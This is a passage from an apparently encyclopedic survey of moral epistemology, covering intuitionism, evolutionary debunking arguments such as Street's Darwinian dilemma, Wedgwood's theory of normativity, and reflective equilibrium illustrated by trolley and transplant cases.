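Williamson's more basic objection is that he finds no such seemings when he introspects. Boghossian replies that ordinary judgements have no distinctive feel either, yet nobody doubts that you accept dozens of claims about a room as you look round it. Chudnoff adds that you can fail to find something because you have the wrong idea of what you are looking for, just as a child who is mistaken about what Waldo looks like will not find him in the picture.

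### Innocent until proven guilty

If intuitions are distinct experiences, the simplest explanation of why they justify beliefs is a principle that Huemer calls phenomenal conservatism:

If it seems to you that p, and you have no defeaters, then you have at least some justification for believing that p.

The principle covers sight, memory and introspection as well as intuition. There are two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that things are not as they seem, as when a stick half under water looks bent but feels straight. An undercutting defeater is a reason not to rely on how things seem, as when you learn that red lamps are lighting a wall that looks red. You have no evidence that the wall isn't red, but you can no longer rely on how it looks.

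Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, discusses two kinds of reason to doubt moral intuitions. The first is that they can conflict. Most people think it is seriously wrong to leave a child to drown in a shallow pond, but not seriously wrong to give nothing to famine relief. They also think that whether we must help someone doesn't depend on how conspicuous their suffering is. Peter Unger argues that conspicuousness explains the different reactions to the pond and the famine. If he is right, these intuitions conflict, and each gives us some reason to doubt the others. An intuition can also lose its force if we learn that our culture would have given it to us whether or not it was true. Huemer proposes giving less weight to the intuitions most open to bias, and he expects this to lead us to revise much of common-sense morality.

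Huemer's principle is more permissive than Ross's account. Ross required maturity and attention, and Laurence BonJour thinks that an intuition justifies a belief only if it follows reasonably careful thought. For Huemer, even a cursory glance gives some justification, though this is usually defeated by our knowledge that careless thinking leads to mistakes.

His main argument is that nobody can reject the principle without undermining their own position:

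1. Every belief that is a serious candidate for being justified rests on how things seem.
2. A belief is justified only if what it rests on is a source of justification.
3. So if seemings are not a source of justification, no belief is justified, including the belief that they are not.

Hasan argues in *Phenomenal conservatism, classical foundationalism, and internalist justification* that Huemer's argument that seemings justify beliefs fails. BonJour objects that it shows at most that *some* seemings justify beliefs. A critic could trust her eyes and her sense of logic, reject Huemer's principle on that basis, and still give moral intuitions no weight. Huemer replies that she has to identify a relevant difference between the seemings she trusts and those she doesn't. She can answer that we know roughly how a cat on the couch causes someone to see a cat there, whereas, as Huemer himself says,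 the explanation of why intuitions are reliable is more controversial.

### Seeming to see why

Chudnoff and John Bengson think that an intuition justifies a belief because of what it is like to have the intuition. Bengson thinks that an intuition presents its subject to you instead of merely representing it. For example, seeing a red light presents the light to you, while guessing that the light is red only represents it as red. Chudnoff thinks that an intuition makes you feel that you are aware of something that makes the claim true.

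His example, which Boghossian discusses, is about two circles of different sizes. If you imagine sliding one across the other, you come to realise that they can never cross at more than two points, and you seem to see this *in* the imagined circles. A hunch that a coin will land heads involves no such apparent insight. Similarly, when you think about your neighbour, who has made no other plans because you gave her your word, you may seem to be aware of what makes the promise matter.

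But moral intuitions are often not like this. Boghossian observes that in the trolley case, a verdict strikes people as true without their knowing which features of the case make it true. If only the more revealing kind of intuition justifies belief, many moral intuitions may justify nothing. Illusions also raise a question for Chudnoff's account. Someone who hallucinates a pink rat feels aware of a rat, though there is no rat. An intuition could likewise feel like awareness of what makes a principle true even though the principle is false.

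### Bealer's guarantee

Bealer holds that intuitions come from understanding alone, and that anyone who fully possesses a concept will necessarily have mostly true intuitions about how it applies. Some of these intuitions can be false, as the set-theory axiom shows, but Bealer claims only that most are true. His view would explain well why we can trust our intuitions about squares, since someone who regularly found it intuitive that squares have five sides would not have the concept of a square.

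Bealer's guarantee covers moral principles only if understanding them is enough to point people towards the truth. If moral principles are synthetic, understanding them is not enough. The sadist who understands "wrong" but sees nothing wrong with torture for amusement has a false intuition, and possessing the concept does not correct it. Bealer could reply that the sadist's grasp of the concept must be deficient. But then he would be treating the principle that such torture is wrong as a conceptual truth, and would have to answer the objections to moral fixed points.

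Boghossian, by contrast, now thinks there are two kinds of intuition. Some reveal what is already in our concepts, while moral intuitions reveal the natures of right and wrong. Chudnoff doubts that this division is stable. If you accept both kinds of intuition at face value, it is unclear why your belief should rest on your understanding in one case and on the intuition itself in the other. A larger problem is that Boghossian has not yet explained how an intuition could reveal the nature of wrongness. Bealer had an explanation, but it depended on a link between intuition and understanding that Boghossian gives up.

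### The consistent neo-Nazi

Williamson's objection to Huemer's principle concerns a neo-Nazi whose outlook contains no inconsistencies. As Chudnoff sets it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It seems to the neo-Nazi, on reflection, that he ought to take part in genocide.
2. He has no defeaters for this seeming, because it fits with everything else he believes and feels.
3. So, by Huemer's principle, he is justified in believing that he ought to take part.
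4. Anyone who justifiably believes that he ought to do something is justified in doing it.
5. So he is justified in taking part in genocide.

One could reject step 4. A person's reasons might make a belief reasonable without making it all right to act on that belief. This avoids the worst conclusion but leaves step 3, which is bad enough. Huemer could add that his principle provides only *some* justification, perhaps too little to make the neo-Nazi's belief justified overall. But if genocide seems as right to the neo-Nazi as keeping promises seems to you, it is hard to see how the principle could give him less justification than it gives you.

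Step 2 is easier to challenge than it looks. Real neo-Nazis believe many falsehoods about the people they hate, and ordinary evidence can refute those. To have no defeaters, Williamson's character would need an answer to everyone who told him that genocide is wrong, and he could never feel any pity that counted against his view. Few people, if any, are like that. But Huemer's principle is supposed to hold for every possible person, so Williamson only needs such a person to be possible.

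Chudnoff thinks that philosophers have neglected step 1. Nobody can have a visual experience of a round square, and intuition may have similar limits. If an intuition has to make you feel aware of what makes a claim true, perhaps nobody could have the intuition that they ought to commit genocide. The neo-Nazi would then be mistaking a strong conviction for an intuition. Someone who thinks that an intuition is just a claim's seeming true cannot give this reply, because many horrible claims have seemed true to people.

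The reply also needs an account of the limits on what can seem true. Necessary falsehoods can't all be ruled out, because the set-theory axiom is necessarily false and seems true to almost everyone who considers it. And if the neo-Nazi can mistake a conviction for an intuition, so can we. Your confidence about promises would then be justified only if it came from a genuine intuition, and you might be unable to tell whether it did.

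Someone could instead accept step 3 and say that justification concerns how well a person has managed with what he has to go on. On this view, the neo-Nazi's belief is false and horrible but not unreasonable. The view is consistent, but it makes Huemer's principle less useful for explaining moral knowledge. If the principle gives you and the neo-Nazi the same kind of justification, then something besides that justification and the truth of your belief must make it knowledge.

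### Justification without intuition

Hartry Field thinks that a priori justification has no source. On his view, most beliefs need support from experience or argument, but some are justified by default, and these are the a priori ones. Field combines this with a form of anti-realism about justification, on which principles about what it is reasonable to believe express what is implicit in how we evaluate beliefs, rather than independent standards that our evaluations have to meet.

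Chudnoff allows that this may be the right account of our most basic methods of forming beliefs, but doubts that it extends to a belief about promises. One reason is that the neo-Nazi could belong to a community that treats *his* principles as the default. We could still criticise that community by the standards of our practice, and its members could criticise us by theirs. Field's account does not explain why our default moral beliefs would be more likely to be true.

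Jonathan Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis, Ralph Wedgwood (in a 2019 article) and Declan Smithies also explain justification without intuitions, but they do not make it depend on anyone's practice. On their view, you have justification for believing that promises ought to be kept simply because the principle has a special kind of necessity, which they call epistemic necessity. Nothing in your mind gives you this justification, so everyone has it. The neo-Nazi therefore has justification for believing that genocide is wrong, even if it has never seemed wrong to him. This avoids Williamson's conclusion without any claim about what could appear true to the neo-Nazi.

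Defenders of the view have to explain what epistemic necessity is. It can't be the necessity of conceptual truths if moral principles are synthetic, and it can't be the kind that "Water is H2O" has, since nobody can know that without evidence. Chudnoff's worry about circular explanations applies here too, because defenders usually identify the epistemically necessary truths as the ones we can know a priori.

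A person can also have this justification and still believe the principle for a bad reason, as Vlad did with vampires. Defenders of the view say that psychological differences explain who forms a justified belief. But if someone who believes the principle in the right way is responding neither to an intuition nor to her understanding of the words, they still have to explain what she is responding to.

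## What could connect our moral judgements with moral facts?

Suppose it is a fact that promises give people reasons to keep them, and you believe this because it seems true on reflection. We can still ask why your belief matches the fact. When you believe that it is raining, your belief matches the fact partly because the rain wets your face. Moral realists, who think that moral facts do not depend on what anyone believes or feels, also need to explain why moral beliefs match the facts. Non-naturalists have the hardest task, since most of them think that moral facts do not cause anything.

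### From mathematics to ethics

Philosophers first raised the problem about mathematics. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf compared the claim that there are at least three large cities older than New York with the claim that there are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17. (A perfect number, such as 28, is the sum of its smaller divisors.) If both claims are true in the same way, numbers exist just as cities do. But numbers have no location and affect nobody. If we can know about a thing only when we have some causal connection with it, as Benacerraf assumed, then we cannot know about numbers.

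Many philosophers later gave up that assumption. In 1989 Hartry Field restated the problem without relying on any theory of knowledge. He pointed to a pattern that holds for nearly every mathematical sentence:

If mathematicians accept the sentence, then it is true.

Field thought that such a striking pattern needs an explanation. If someone were right year after year about daily events in a remote village in Nepal, we would look for letters or a telephone rather than put it down to chance. He held that if we had good reason to think nothing could explain the pattern in mathematics, we should become less confident in our mathematical beliefs.

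The moral version concerns the claims that people accept after careful reflection. If most of these claims are true, the reliability challenge is to explain why, other than by luck. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, takes it to be uncontroversial that realists owe some such explanation, though philosophers disagree about how best to understand the challenge. The challenge differs from Harman's argument that moral facts do not help to explain our moral judgements. Our judgements could match the moral facts even if neither explained the other, so a realist can concede Harman's point and still hope to meet the challenge.

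### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The best-known form of the challenge comes from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. For example, ancestors who felt that they ought to feed their children probably left more descendants than those who did not. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the moral facts and argues that both possible answers are bad.

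Suppose natural selection has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the moral facts. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. You might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Reflection does not obviously help, because people assess some of their values by relying on other values, which selection has also influenced.

Suppose instead that there is a relation. The obvious proposal is that ancestors who could detect moral truths were more likely to survive. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is worse science than a simpler rival, which explains our judgements without appealing to their truth. On the rival account, judging that you ought to feed your children makes you more likely to feed them, and this helps them to survive whether or not the judgement is true.

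Some realists defend the tracking account. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the account fail. If he is right, Street has not ruled it out, but a realist would still need evidence that moral truth affected who survived.

Others reply that the dilemma would undermine too much. Selection has also influenced our judgements about what we have reason to *believe*. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, a handout for a 2011 class, describes the common response that Street's argument would therefore also defeat realism about reasons for belief, and that rejecting this second kind of realism is "crazy talk". Street has since accepted the consequence and given up both kinds of realism. Someone who finds that incredible has reason to look for a mistake in her argument, but would still need to find one.

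### Survival as a third factor

Two clocks can agree without affecting each other, because someone has set them both by the same radio signal. David Enoch offers an explanation of this kind, which philosophers call a third-factor explanation. His third factor is survival:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection led our ancestors to value things that helped them survive.
3. So our ancestors tended to value things that really were somewhat good.

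Selection would have favoured the same values even if survival were worthless, so the goodness of survival does not have to cause anything here. But since survival is good, the values that selection favoured are roughly correct, and people can improve on them by reasoning.

One objection is that premise 1 is itself a moral claim, and the challenge was to explain why we should expect our moral claims to be true. Enoch's defenders point out that we do something similar when we explain why our eyes are reliable, since scientists learned about light, lenses and retinas partly by looking. If we can't use a source of belief to explain its own reliability, we can't explain the reliability of any basic source.

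But scientists who studied the eye could have discovered that it misleads us, and in some conditions they did. It is hard to see how a third-factor explanation could similarly reveal that our moral beliefs are mistaken. Imagine a people whose ancestors survived by raiding their neighbours, and who consequently admire raiding. One of their philosophers could say that successful raiding is good, that selection led his people to value it, and that their values are therefore roughly correct. Enoch can reply that the first premise is false. He is surely right, but the philosopher would say the same about any premise of Enoch's that condemned raiding. So Enoch has shown how our moral beliefs could be reliable without a miracle if they are roughly true, but he has not given someone who has come to doubt them an independent way to check them.

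In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) considers the normative claim that, roughly, pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. He tries to avoid assuming a moral truth by considering both possibilities. If the claim is true, he argues, the realist can accept one side of Street's dilemma, and if it is false, the realist can accept the other. Either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the realist's worries about knowledge. This is a good reply to the charge that realism is inconsistent with what we know about evolution. But if selection has made us care about pleasure and pain and they do not matter, then we are badly wrong about a great deal. Even if a realist can accept that possibility, it doesn't help explain how you know about promises.

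Survival also accounts for only part of morality. Selection presumably favoured caring more about relatives than about strangers, but many people have concluded on reflection that a stranger's suffering matters just as much. If they are right, they have reasoned their way from partly mistaken values to better ones, and Enoch needs to explain how.

### If the truths could not have been different

Justin Clarke-Doane suspects there is much less to explain than Field and Street suppose. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees in a room that happens to be at 20 degrees, its reading is right, but we shouldn't trust it, for two reasons. It would still have shown 20 if the room had been colder. And since the temperature changes from day to day, it could easily have been wrong. Philosophers call a belief sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false, and safe if she could not easily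 have been wrong in forming it as she did.

If the principle that it is wrong to torture people for fun is necessary, there is no possible situation in which it is false and people believe it anyway. On the standard way of understanding the conditional that defines sensitivity, belief in the principle is therefore automatically sensitive. To show that the belief is also safe, we need only show that people could not easily have believed something else. An evolutionary explanation might help. If selection made it almost inevitable that creatures like us would condemn such torture, our belief could not easily have been false.

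According to Clarke-Doane, a discovery about the origin of our beliefs should make us give them up only if it gives us reason to doubt that they are true, sensitive or safe. A realist who can show that basic moral truths are necessary and that our beliefs in them are stable has therefore met the challenge as far as anyone can.

Clarke-Doane supports this by comparing ethics with mathematics. Critics of moral realism often say that evolution explains why our arithmetic is reliable, because mistakes about numbers are dangerous. An ancestor who sees two lions go behind a bush, one after the other, but believes that one and one make zero, might walk over and be eaten. But he points out that the danger comes from the lions, not from the number two. We can describe it without mentioning numbers: there is a lion behind the bush, and there is a different lion behind the bush too. An ancestor who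 got this right would have survived whether or not numbers exist. So if Street's argument defeats moral realism, it seems to threaten realism about numbers too.

Clarke-Doane also thinks that mathematicians have a reply that moralists lack. A pluralist about sets holds that there are many kinds of set and every consistent set theory correctly describes one of them. On this view, if mathematicians had adopted different axioms, they would have had true beliefs about different sets, so it does not matter that their beliefs could easily have been different. Pluralism helps less in ethics, because even if you have true beliefs about several rival oughts, you still have to decide what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, calls this a "new open question" and suggests that normative knowledge may be neither necessary nor sufficient for settling what to do.

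Critics can question whether the truths are necessary or the beliefs stable. If Rosen is right that moral principles have only a weaker, normative kind of necessity, they could have been false, and we have to ask what people would then have believed. On stability, Darwin wrote that if humans lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it their sacred duty to kill their brothers. Whether this shows that our beliefs could *easily* have been different depends on how easily we could have lived like bees. The example of the child whose teachers admired cheats raises a more ordinary worry, since real children grow up with very different views about honesty, loyalty and revenge.

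A deeper objection is that a belief can be safe and sensitive by accident. Suppose everyone in a tribe believes a long equation because of an inherited quirk of the brain, which selection preserved because it also helps them sleep. The equation is true and, as a mathematical truth, could not have been false. No member of the tribe could easily have doubted it. Yet they don't seem to know it. David Faraci and others conclude that knowledge requires some explanatory connection between a belief and the fact. Clarke-Doane can ask why the tribe should give up a belief that could not easily have been wrong. But its members would not be foolish to want to check the equation once they heard about the quirk.

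### Wedgwood's answer

In a passage quoted in McPherson's *Unnatural Normativity?*, Gideon Rosen suggested how we might gain moral knowledge if nothing deeper connected our beliefs with the facts. He said we may simply learn moral principles from our parents and then revise them in the light of experience and reflection. Our reliability would then depend on whether our culture was lucky enough to start with roughly true principles. McPherson thinks that someone who knew that her moral beliefs depended on such luck might lose her claim to moral knowledge.

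Ralph Wedgwood wants to explain why our moral judgements match the moral facts, rather than attribute the match to luck. He outlined an explanation in *How we know what ought to be* (2006) and developed it at length in *The Nature of Normativity* (2007). He is a realist and a non-naturalist, but he thinks the connection comes from what it takes to have thoughts at all, so we don't need a special sense to detect normative facts.

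Wedgwood's slogan is that "the intentional is normative". An intentional state is one that is about something, such as a belief about the weather or a fear of dogs. Wedgwood holds that standards of rationality and correctness are part of what makes each of these states what it is. On his view, a state to which standards such as truth and evidence did not apply at all would not be a belief.

He similarly says that the rules for using a concept rationally make it the concept it is and determine what it refers to. For example, if you believe "It is cold and wet", rationality requires you to believe that it is cold and that it is wet. Schroeder explains in his review, *The Nature of Normativity*, that a concept refers to the weakest thing that would make the required inferences valid. For "and", this is the truth of both parts. If the truth of one part were enough, you could go wrong by inferring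 the other, and nothing more than the truth of both is needed.

The rule for the practical "ought" leads from a belief to a plan. If you believe that you ought to drive your neighbour on Thursday, rationality requires you to make driving her part of your ideal plan. So the claim that you ought to drive her is true if its truth would make it correct to plan on doing so. Speakers on Earth and Moral Twin Earth use "ought" to make plans in the same way, so Wedgwood can say that they disagree.

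Wedgwood next argues that anyone who has a concept must have some disposition to use it rationally. If a person had no tendency to draw any sensible inference with the concept *and*, it would be strange to say that she had the concept. But she could have it without any tendency to misuse it. Wedgwood therefore thinks of having a concept as an ability, and holds that only our rational dispositions determine which concepts we have.

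A disposition does not always show itself. A vase wrapped in padding is still fragile. A man who tends to wear green may not wear his green paisley shirt, because he also tends to avoid paisley. Similarly, people can be disposed to judge rationally and still judge badly, because fear or self-interest gets in the way.

The rule for "ought" covers what to do once you have made a judgement, but not which judgement to make. Wedgwood fills this gap with dispositions that belong to other states, such as desire and admiration. As Lenman describes the theory in *Uggles and Muggles* (2010), the ability to admire people includes some disposition to admire what is admirable. Our normative intuitions come from exercising such dispositions or from simulating them in imagination. When you imagine your neighbour waiting at her gate and recoil from the thought of leaving her there, your reaction comes partly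 from a disposition that responds to real reasons, so it is some indication that you ought not to leave her.

Wedgwood compares this with the senses. He thinks having sensory experience at all involves a disposition to have accurate experiences in normal conditions. This gives experience an essential connection with the truth, and makes it rational to trust your eyes before you have any evidence that they are reliable. He thinks intuitions have such a connection too, but a weak one, and that we should correct them by comparing them with one another.

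If the account works, it explains why moral beliefs match moral facts better than chance would predict, because people who had no tendency to get such matters right would not be thinking about what they ought to do. Moral knowledge would not need to come from observation, since our ability to think would supply it. On Wedgwood's view, people form new attitudes in response to what their existing ones make rational, so normative facts cause some of what we think. He can therefore reject Harman's assumption that such facts explain nothing.

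### The planet Ug

In his objection, Lenman imagines a planet called Ug, where two kinds of animal live. Huggles are simple creatures that have no language but can feel pain. Uggles speak, argue and plan as well as we do, and they love torturing Huggles more than anything else. They get no food or other benefit from it. They admire those who do it inventively, and they do not change their minds however carefully they reflect.

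Ugwood, an Uggle philosopher, has written a book with the same title and theory as Wedgwood's. He admires a colleague, Professor Ugbad, for finding new ways to cause unspeakable pain. Ugwood reasons that admiration involves a disposition to respond to what is admirable, so his admiration is a reliable sign that Ugbad's actions are admirable. But those actions are hateful, so there is something wrong with the theory if it gives Ugwood a good reason to trust his intuitions.

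Wedgwood cannot say that the Uggles' concepts are defective, because he denies that there are defective concepts. He points out that there is nothing wrong with the concept *witch*, since we need it to think that there are no witches. He could say instead that the Uggles have a different concept, so that "admirable" in their language does not mean what it means in ours. But then they would not disagree with us when they praise Ugbad, and they plainly seem to. The natural thing to say is that they have our concept and apply it wrongly. But then having the concept does not bring a disposition to apply it correctly, and Wedgwood's explanation of our reliability fails.

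Wedgwood's best reply is probably that the Uggles do have the right disposition, but that sadism keeps it from showing, as padding keeps a fragile vase from breaking. Perhaps nobody could admire things at all without some tendency to respond to suffering. Lenman's story does not refute this, because he has only stipulated that the Uggles reason well. But if a whole species can have the right disposition without its ever affecting what they admire, you can't be confident that your own intuitions come from it.

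Lenman also thinks that Wedgwood's comparison with the senses fails. We have several senses, and they agree with one another and with what other people report. They also help us act successfully. If you are hungry and rely on your eyes, you will probably find food, but if you rely on tea leaves you will stay hungry. And science, which began with sensory experience, now explains in detail how that experience works. Nobody has a similar explanation of how intuition responds to normative facts, which have no place in scientific theories.

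### Athena and the Trojans

McPherson disputes the link between having a concept and being disposed to use it well. He imagines Athena, who used the word "or" normally until a logician convinced her that you may infer "p or q" only if you accept both p and q. With practice she lost her old habits. She now refuses to infer "It is raining or snowing" from "It is raining", and she defends her refusal with clever arguments. McPherson thinks she still has the concept *or* but is deeply confused about it. Yet she no longer has the rational disposition that Wedgwood's theory requires.

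Wedgwood allows that a person can have a concept partly because of how other people in her community use it. This does not help much with Athena, who will not defer to anyone. It also creates a problem, because someone who has a moral concept only because she defers to others may be unreliable whenever they are not there to ask.

R. M. Hare described a case that is closer to ethics and much like Moral Twin Earth. In it, a community uses "good" to commend what we think is vicious. Like the Uggles, its members seem to share our concept but have no tendency to apply it to the right things.

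Even if everyone did have the right disposition, McPherson doubts that this would justify trusting intuition. Suppose that you can learn about something only by asking Achaeans or Trojans. You know nothing about the honesty of the Achaeans. You know that at least one Trojan always tells the truth, but not which one, and you have no idea how many of the others lie. This would be a silly reason to trust the Trojans more than the Achaeans. Similarly, if you know only that one of the dispositions behind your intuitions leads towards the truth, and not how many others lead away from it, you have no better reason to trust those intuitions. Wedgwood can say that the good disposition prevails in normal conditions, but he then needs some reason to think that our conditions are normal. On Ug, the good disposition fails in the usual conditions.

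### What the theory leaves out

Schroeder's review praises the ambition of *The Nature of Normativity* but finds its central theory unfinished. Early in the book, Wedgwood argues that a rational person who judges that she ought to do something will intend to do it, and he rejects rival theories because they can't explain this. But he later describes a kind of case in which that claim is false.

Suppose there are three envelopes, A, B and C. You know that C contains £900 and that one of A and B contains £1,000 while the other is empty, but you don't know which is which. If you ought to take the envelope with the most money, you know that you ought to take either A or B. Yet it is rational to intend to take C. Wedgwood therefore connects "ought" with your *ideal* plan, the one you would act on if you knew everything relevant. Schroeder replies that people never know everything relevant, so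 it is unclear whether they always have ideal plans, or why it would be irrational not to form one. If the link between "ought" and planning is this loose, it is less obvious that the link could fix what the concept refers to.

Schroeder also asks why certain inferences are rational for a thinker. Wedgwood can't appeal to what the thinker's concept refers to, since the inferences are supposed to determine that. He answers that physical facts about the thinker make the inferences rational, but does not say which facts or why. Schroeder wonders whether this is only a more sophisticated kind of quietism, the refusal to answer such demands for explanation. Still, he would bet on Wedgwood's theory if any theory of this general kind is on the right track. Käsper (2008), in *Ralph Wedgwood, The Nature of Normativity*, argues that if our standards of rationality come from successful survival and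 reproduction, we still need to know why they should correspond to objective normative truths.

Wedgwood's metaphysics raises a further problem. He holds that normative properties are not reducible to physical ones, although physical facts necessitate them. He explains this necessitation partly by contingent facts about our world, so the connections might be different in a very different kind of world. McPherson asks us to imagine two worlds that are physically identical and the same in everything anyone experiences. In one, a certain act of causing pain is wrong, and in the other it is not. He can't believe that both worlds are possible, and most people will probably agree.

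If they are not both possible, Wedgwood needs to explain why. He could say that the nature of wrongness determines which acts are wrong. But by his own definition of reduction, wrongness would then reduce to the conditions that make acts wrong. McPherson suspects that an account of moral knowledge like Wedgwood's might succeed only if its defender gave up non-naturalism.

Preston Werner argued in 2018 that no appeal to competence with moral concepts can give non-naturalists what they want. Roughly, competence guarantees true beliefs only if the way we are disposed to use "wrong" helps to determine what it refers to. But then people with different dispositions could be equally competent and refer to something else, and each group would know what is wrong in its own sense of the word. Non-naturalists think that real wrongness has an authority that binds both groups, whatever they care about,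 and competence with your own word does not tell you that it refers to the property with this authority. If "wrong" instead refers to the authoritative property regardless of how we are disposed to use it, competence no longer guarantees that our beliefs about it are true.

This is also a problem for anyone who hopes to explain moral knowledge by moral fixed points. Wedgwood can give the same answer as he gives to the problem of rival oughts, that the role of "ought" picks out the same property for everyone. But he would then have to say that the Uggles are wrong about that property, and again explain why their competence has not led them to it.

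### Making the facts depend on us

There is less to explain if moral facts depend on our attitudes. Street accepts that they do, and argues that antirealists can reconcile evaluative truth with the many non-rational causes of our values. Her own view, a form of constructivism, is that you have reason to do whatever follows from your values and the non-moral facts, by the standards that are part of valuing anything at all. If you value keeping your word more than an evening's pleasure, and nothing else you value counts against it, then you have reason to drive your neighbour.

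On this view, selection gave our ancestors values, and what they had reason to do followed from those values, so selection did not have to lead them towards truths that were already there. People can still make mistakes, since they might misjudge the facts or fail to notice that going to the concert conflicts with something they care about more. They can find such mistakes by thinking, without any special sense.

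But constructivists have to give up the claim that everyone has reason to avoid cruelty. Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer and whose other values all fit with this. Street accepts that such a person, if there could be one, would have most reason to torture people. She adds that real people are almost never like this, and that the rest of us have every reason to stop him. An Uggle who tortures Huggles would likewise be doing what he has most reason to do. The claim about torture that seemed easiest to know would then be false, if it means that everyone has reason not to torture, whatever they value.

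Expressivists reduce the distance in another way. Like Ayer, they take moral judgements to express attitudes, not to describe independent facts. For Gibbard, judging that you ought to drive your neighbour is, roughly, planning to do so if you are ever in that situation. Unlike Ayer, he and Simon Blackburn think we can still call such judgements true, because saying "It is true that promises give reasons" adds little to saying that promises give reasons.

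Lenman, an expressivist himself, uses the example of Stella, whose friend Simon has seriously injured someone. She cares about Simon and about loyalty, but she also believes in the rule of law and thinks she may have a duty to tell the police. Wedgwood had asked why, on an expressivist view, anyone should agonise over such a question instead of settling for an unjustified answer. Lenman replies that Stella agonises because her concerns conflict and she wants a decision she can live with and defend to other people, including Simon. We can understand this without supposing that she is trying to detect a normative property. Nor do we need such a property to understand the Uggles, who express what they care about when they call torture good, as we do when we call it bad.

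Expressivists can also answer the reliability challenge from within morality. If you think cruelty is wrong, and your upbringing taught you to hate it, you can conclude that your upbringing led you to the right view. Blackburn thinks you can't step outside all your attitudes to check whether they match the facts, and that you don't need to. But this answer is very close to Enoch's explanation, and an Uggle could use it too.

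Street pressed this point against expressivists in 2011. Blackburn wants to say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. If he means this as a realist would, he has to explain how we came to have the right attitudes out of all those that selection might have given us. If he means only to express his disapproval of cruelty, including cruelty in a world where everyone approves of it, he has nothing further to explain. But then, when he calls the Uggles mistaken, he is relying on attitudes they do not share.

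## How does reflection on particular cases lead to moral knowledge?

In practice, people test a moral judgement against their other moral judgements, because nobody can check it directly against the moral facts. Suppose you blame a friend for reading her son's diary, but last year you read your daughter's and thought it was fine. You will probably look for a difference between the two cases, and if you can't find one, you will have to change your mind about one of them. Philosophers have developed this habit into a method called reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

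### Which judgements to start from

Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to explain how we justify rules of inference, as Beisbart and Brun recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024). We keep a rule because it fits the inferences we are prepared to make, and we give up an inference because it breaks a rule we are not prepared to change. Goodman thought this circularity was harmless because we can revise either side. John Rawls named the method and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

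Rawls started from considered judgements, which people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge well. This excludes judgements people make when they are badly informed or upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Rawls also set aside judgements that people make hesitantly. A considered judgement can be about a single case or a general principle. Even the firmest, such as the judgement that slavery is wrong, is only provisionally fixed.

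These conditions may exclude too much. The encyclopedia entry describes someone with far-right commitments who still sees some appeal in equality and liberty, but has little confidence in either. If he discards his hesitant judgements, he loses the ones most likely to change his mind. And a woman who thinks her employer is treating her unfairly has an interest in the answer, but it would be perverse to make her exclude this judgement. In *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) conclude that people should include such judgements and consider the doubts about them later. This takes longer, but it lets people learn from judgements they would otherwise have discarded at the start.

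### Killing one to save five

Suppose you begin with the principle that you ought to do whatever saves the most lives. If a lifeboat can reach either five people on one rock or one person on another, most people think the crew should go to the five, and the principle explains why.

In one hypothetical case, a surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants. A healthy man has come in for a check-up, and his organs would suit all five. The surgeon could save the five by killing him. Your principle implies that she ought to, but almost everyone judges that she ought not.

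The killing still seems wrong even if nobody will ever find out about it. You have therefore learned that you don't object to it only because news of it would frighten people away from hospitals and cause more deaths in the end. Pointing to that effect can't save the principle, so you have to give up either the principle or the verdict that the killing is wrong. It is reasonable to give up the principle, because you are more confident of the verdict and the lifeboat case supports many other principles equally well.

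The case does not show which principle should replace the one you rejected. You could say that surgeons must not harm their own patients, but that would still allow a passing stranger to kill the man for his organs, which seems no better. So you try a broader principle, that you should save as many lives as you can *without killing anyone*.

In another case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers. A bystander can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. The no-killing principle forbids this, but most people think she may pull the switch. If you trust this verdict, you need to find a relevant difference between her and the surgeon. One difference is that the surgeon needs the man she kills, since she could not have saved anyone without him. The bystander doesn't need the worker on the side track, and her plan would have worked even better if he had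 stayed at home. This suggests a third principle: save as many lives as you can, but don't kill anyone *as a means* of saving others.

This principle fits the lifeboat, the surgeon and the switch. It also explains why it seems wrong to push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley, since that plan requires his body. You did not use the bridge case to construct the principle, so its fit with that case is some evidence that it does more than summarise your initial verdicts.

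But Philippa Foot described a hospital that can save five patients with a gas whose manufacture will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who can't be moved. His death would not help anyone, so the hospital would not be killing him as a means, yet making the gas seems wrong. Perhaps the difference is that the trolley was going to kill somebody anyway, while the hospital would create a new danger.

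You could revise the principle again, or you could reconsider the verdict about the switch. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who had long accepted that verdict, rejected it in 2008. She imagined that the bystander could also turn the trolley onto herself. If the bystander would not give up her own life for the five, Thomson argued, she can't decently make the worker give up his, and she doesn't gain the right to do so in the original case just because she can't sacrifice herself there. If Thomson is right, you can use a judgement about who may impose a sacrifice on whom to correct your verdict about the switch. You gave up the no-killing principle because of that verdict, so you can return to the principle, which also condemns making the gas. Many philosophers still think the bystander may pull the switch, and they still need to find a principle.

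### Imagined cases and actual ones

The dying patients and the matching organs are part of the story, so you need no evidence for them. Your verdict can therefore be a priori, as it could when you merely supposed that someone had made a promise.

A disciplinary board's verdict on a real surgeon is partly a priori and partly empirical, because the board also needs records, witnesses and probably a post-mortem.

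Even a verdict about an imagined case can rest on experience without your noticing. If the story leaves out whether the transplants will work, you may fill the gap with what you know about hospitals, and condemn the surgeon partly because you expect her to fail. You can deal with this, as with the worry about publicity, by adding the missing fact and seeing whether your verdict changes.

### Adding background theories

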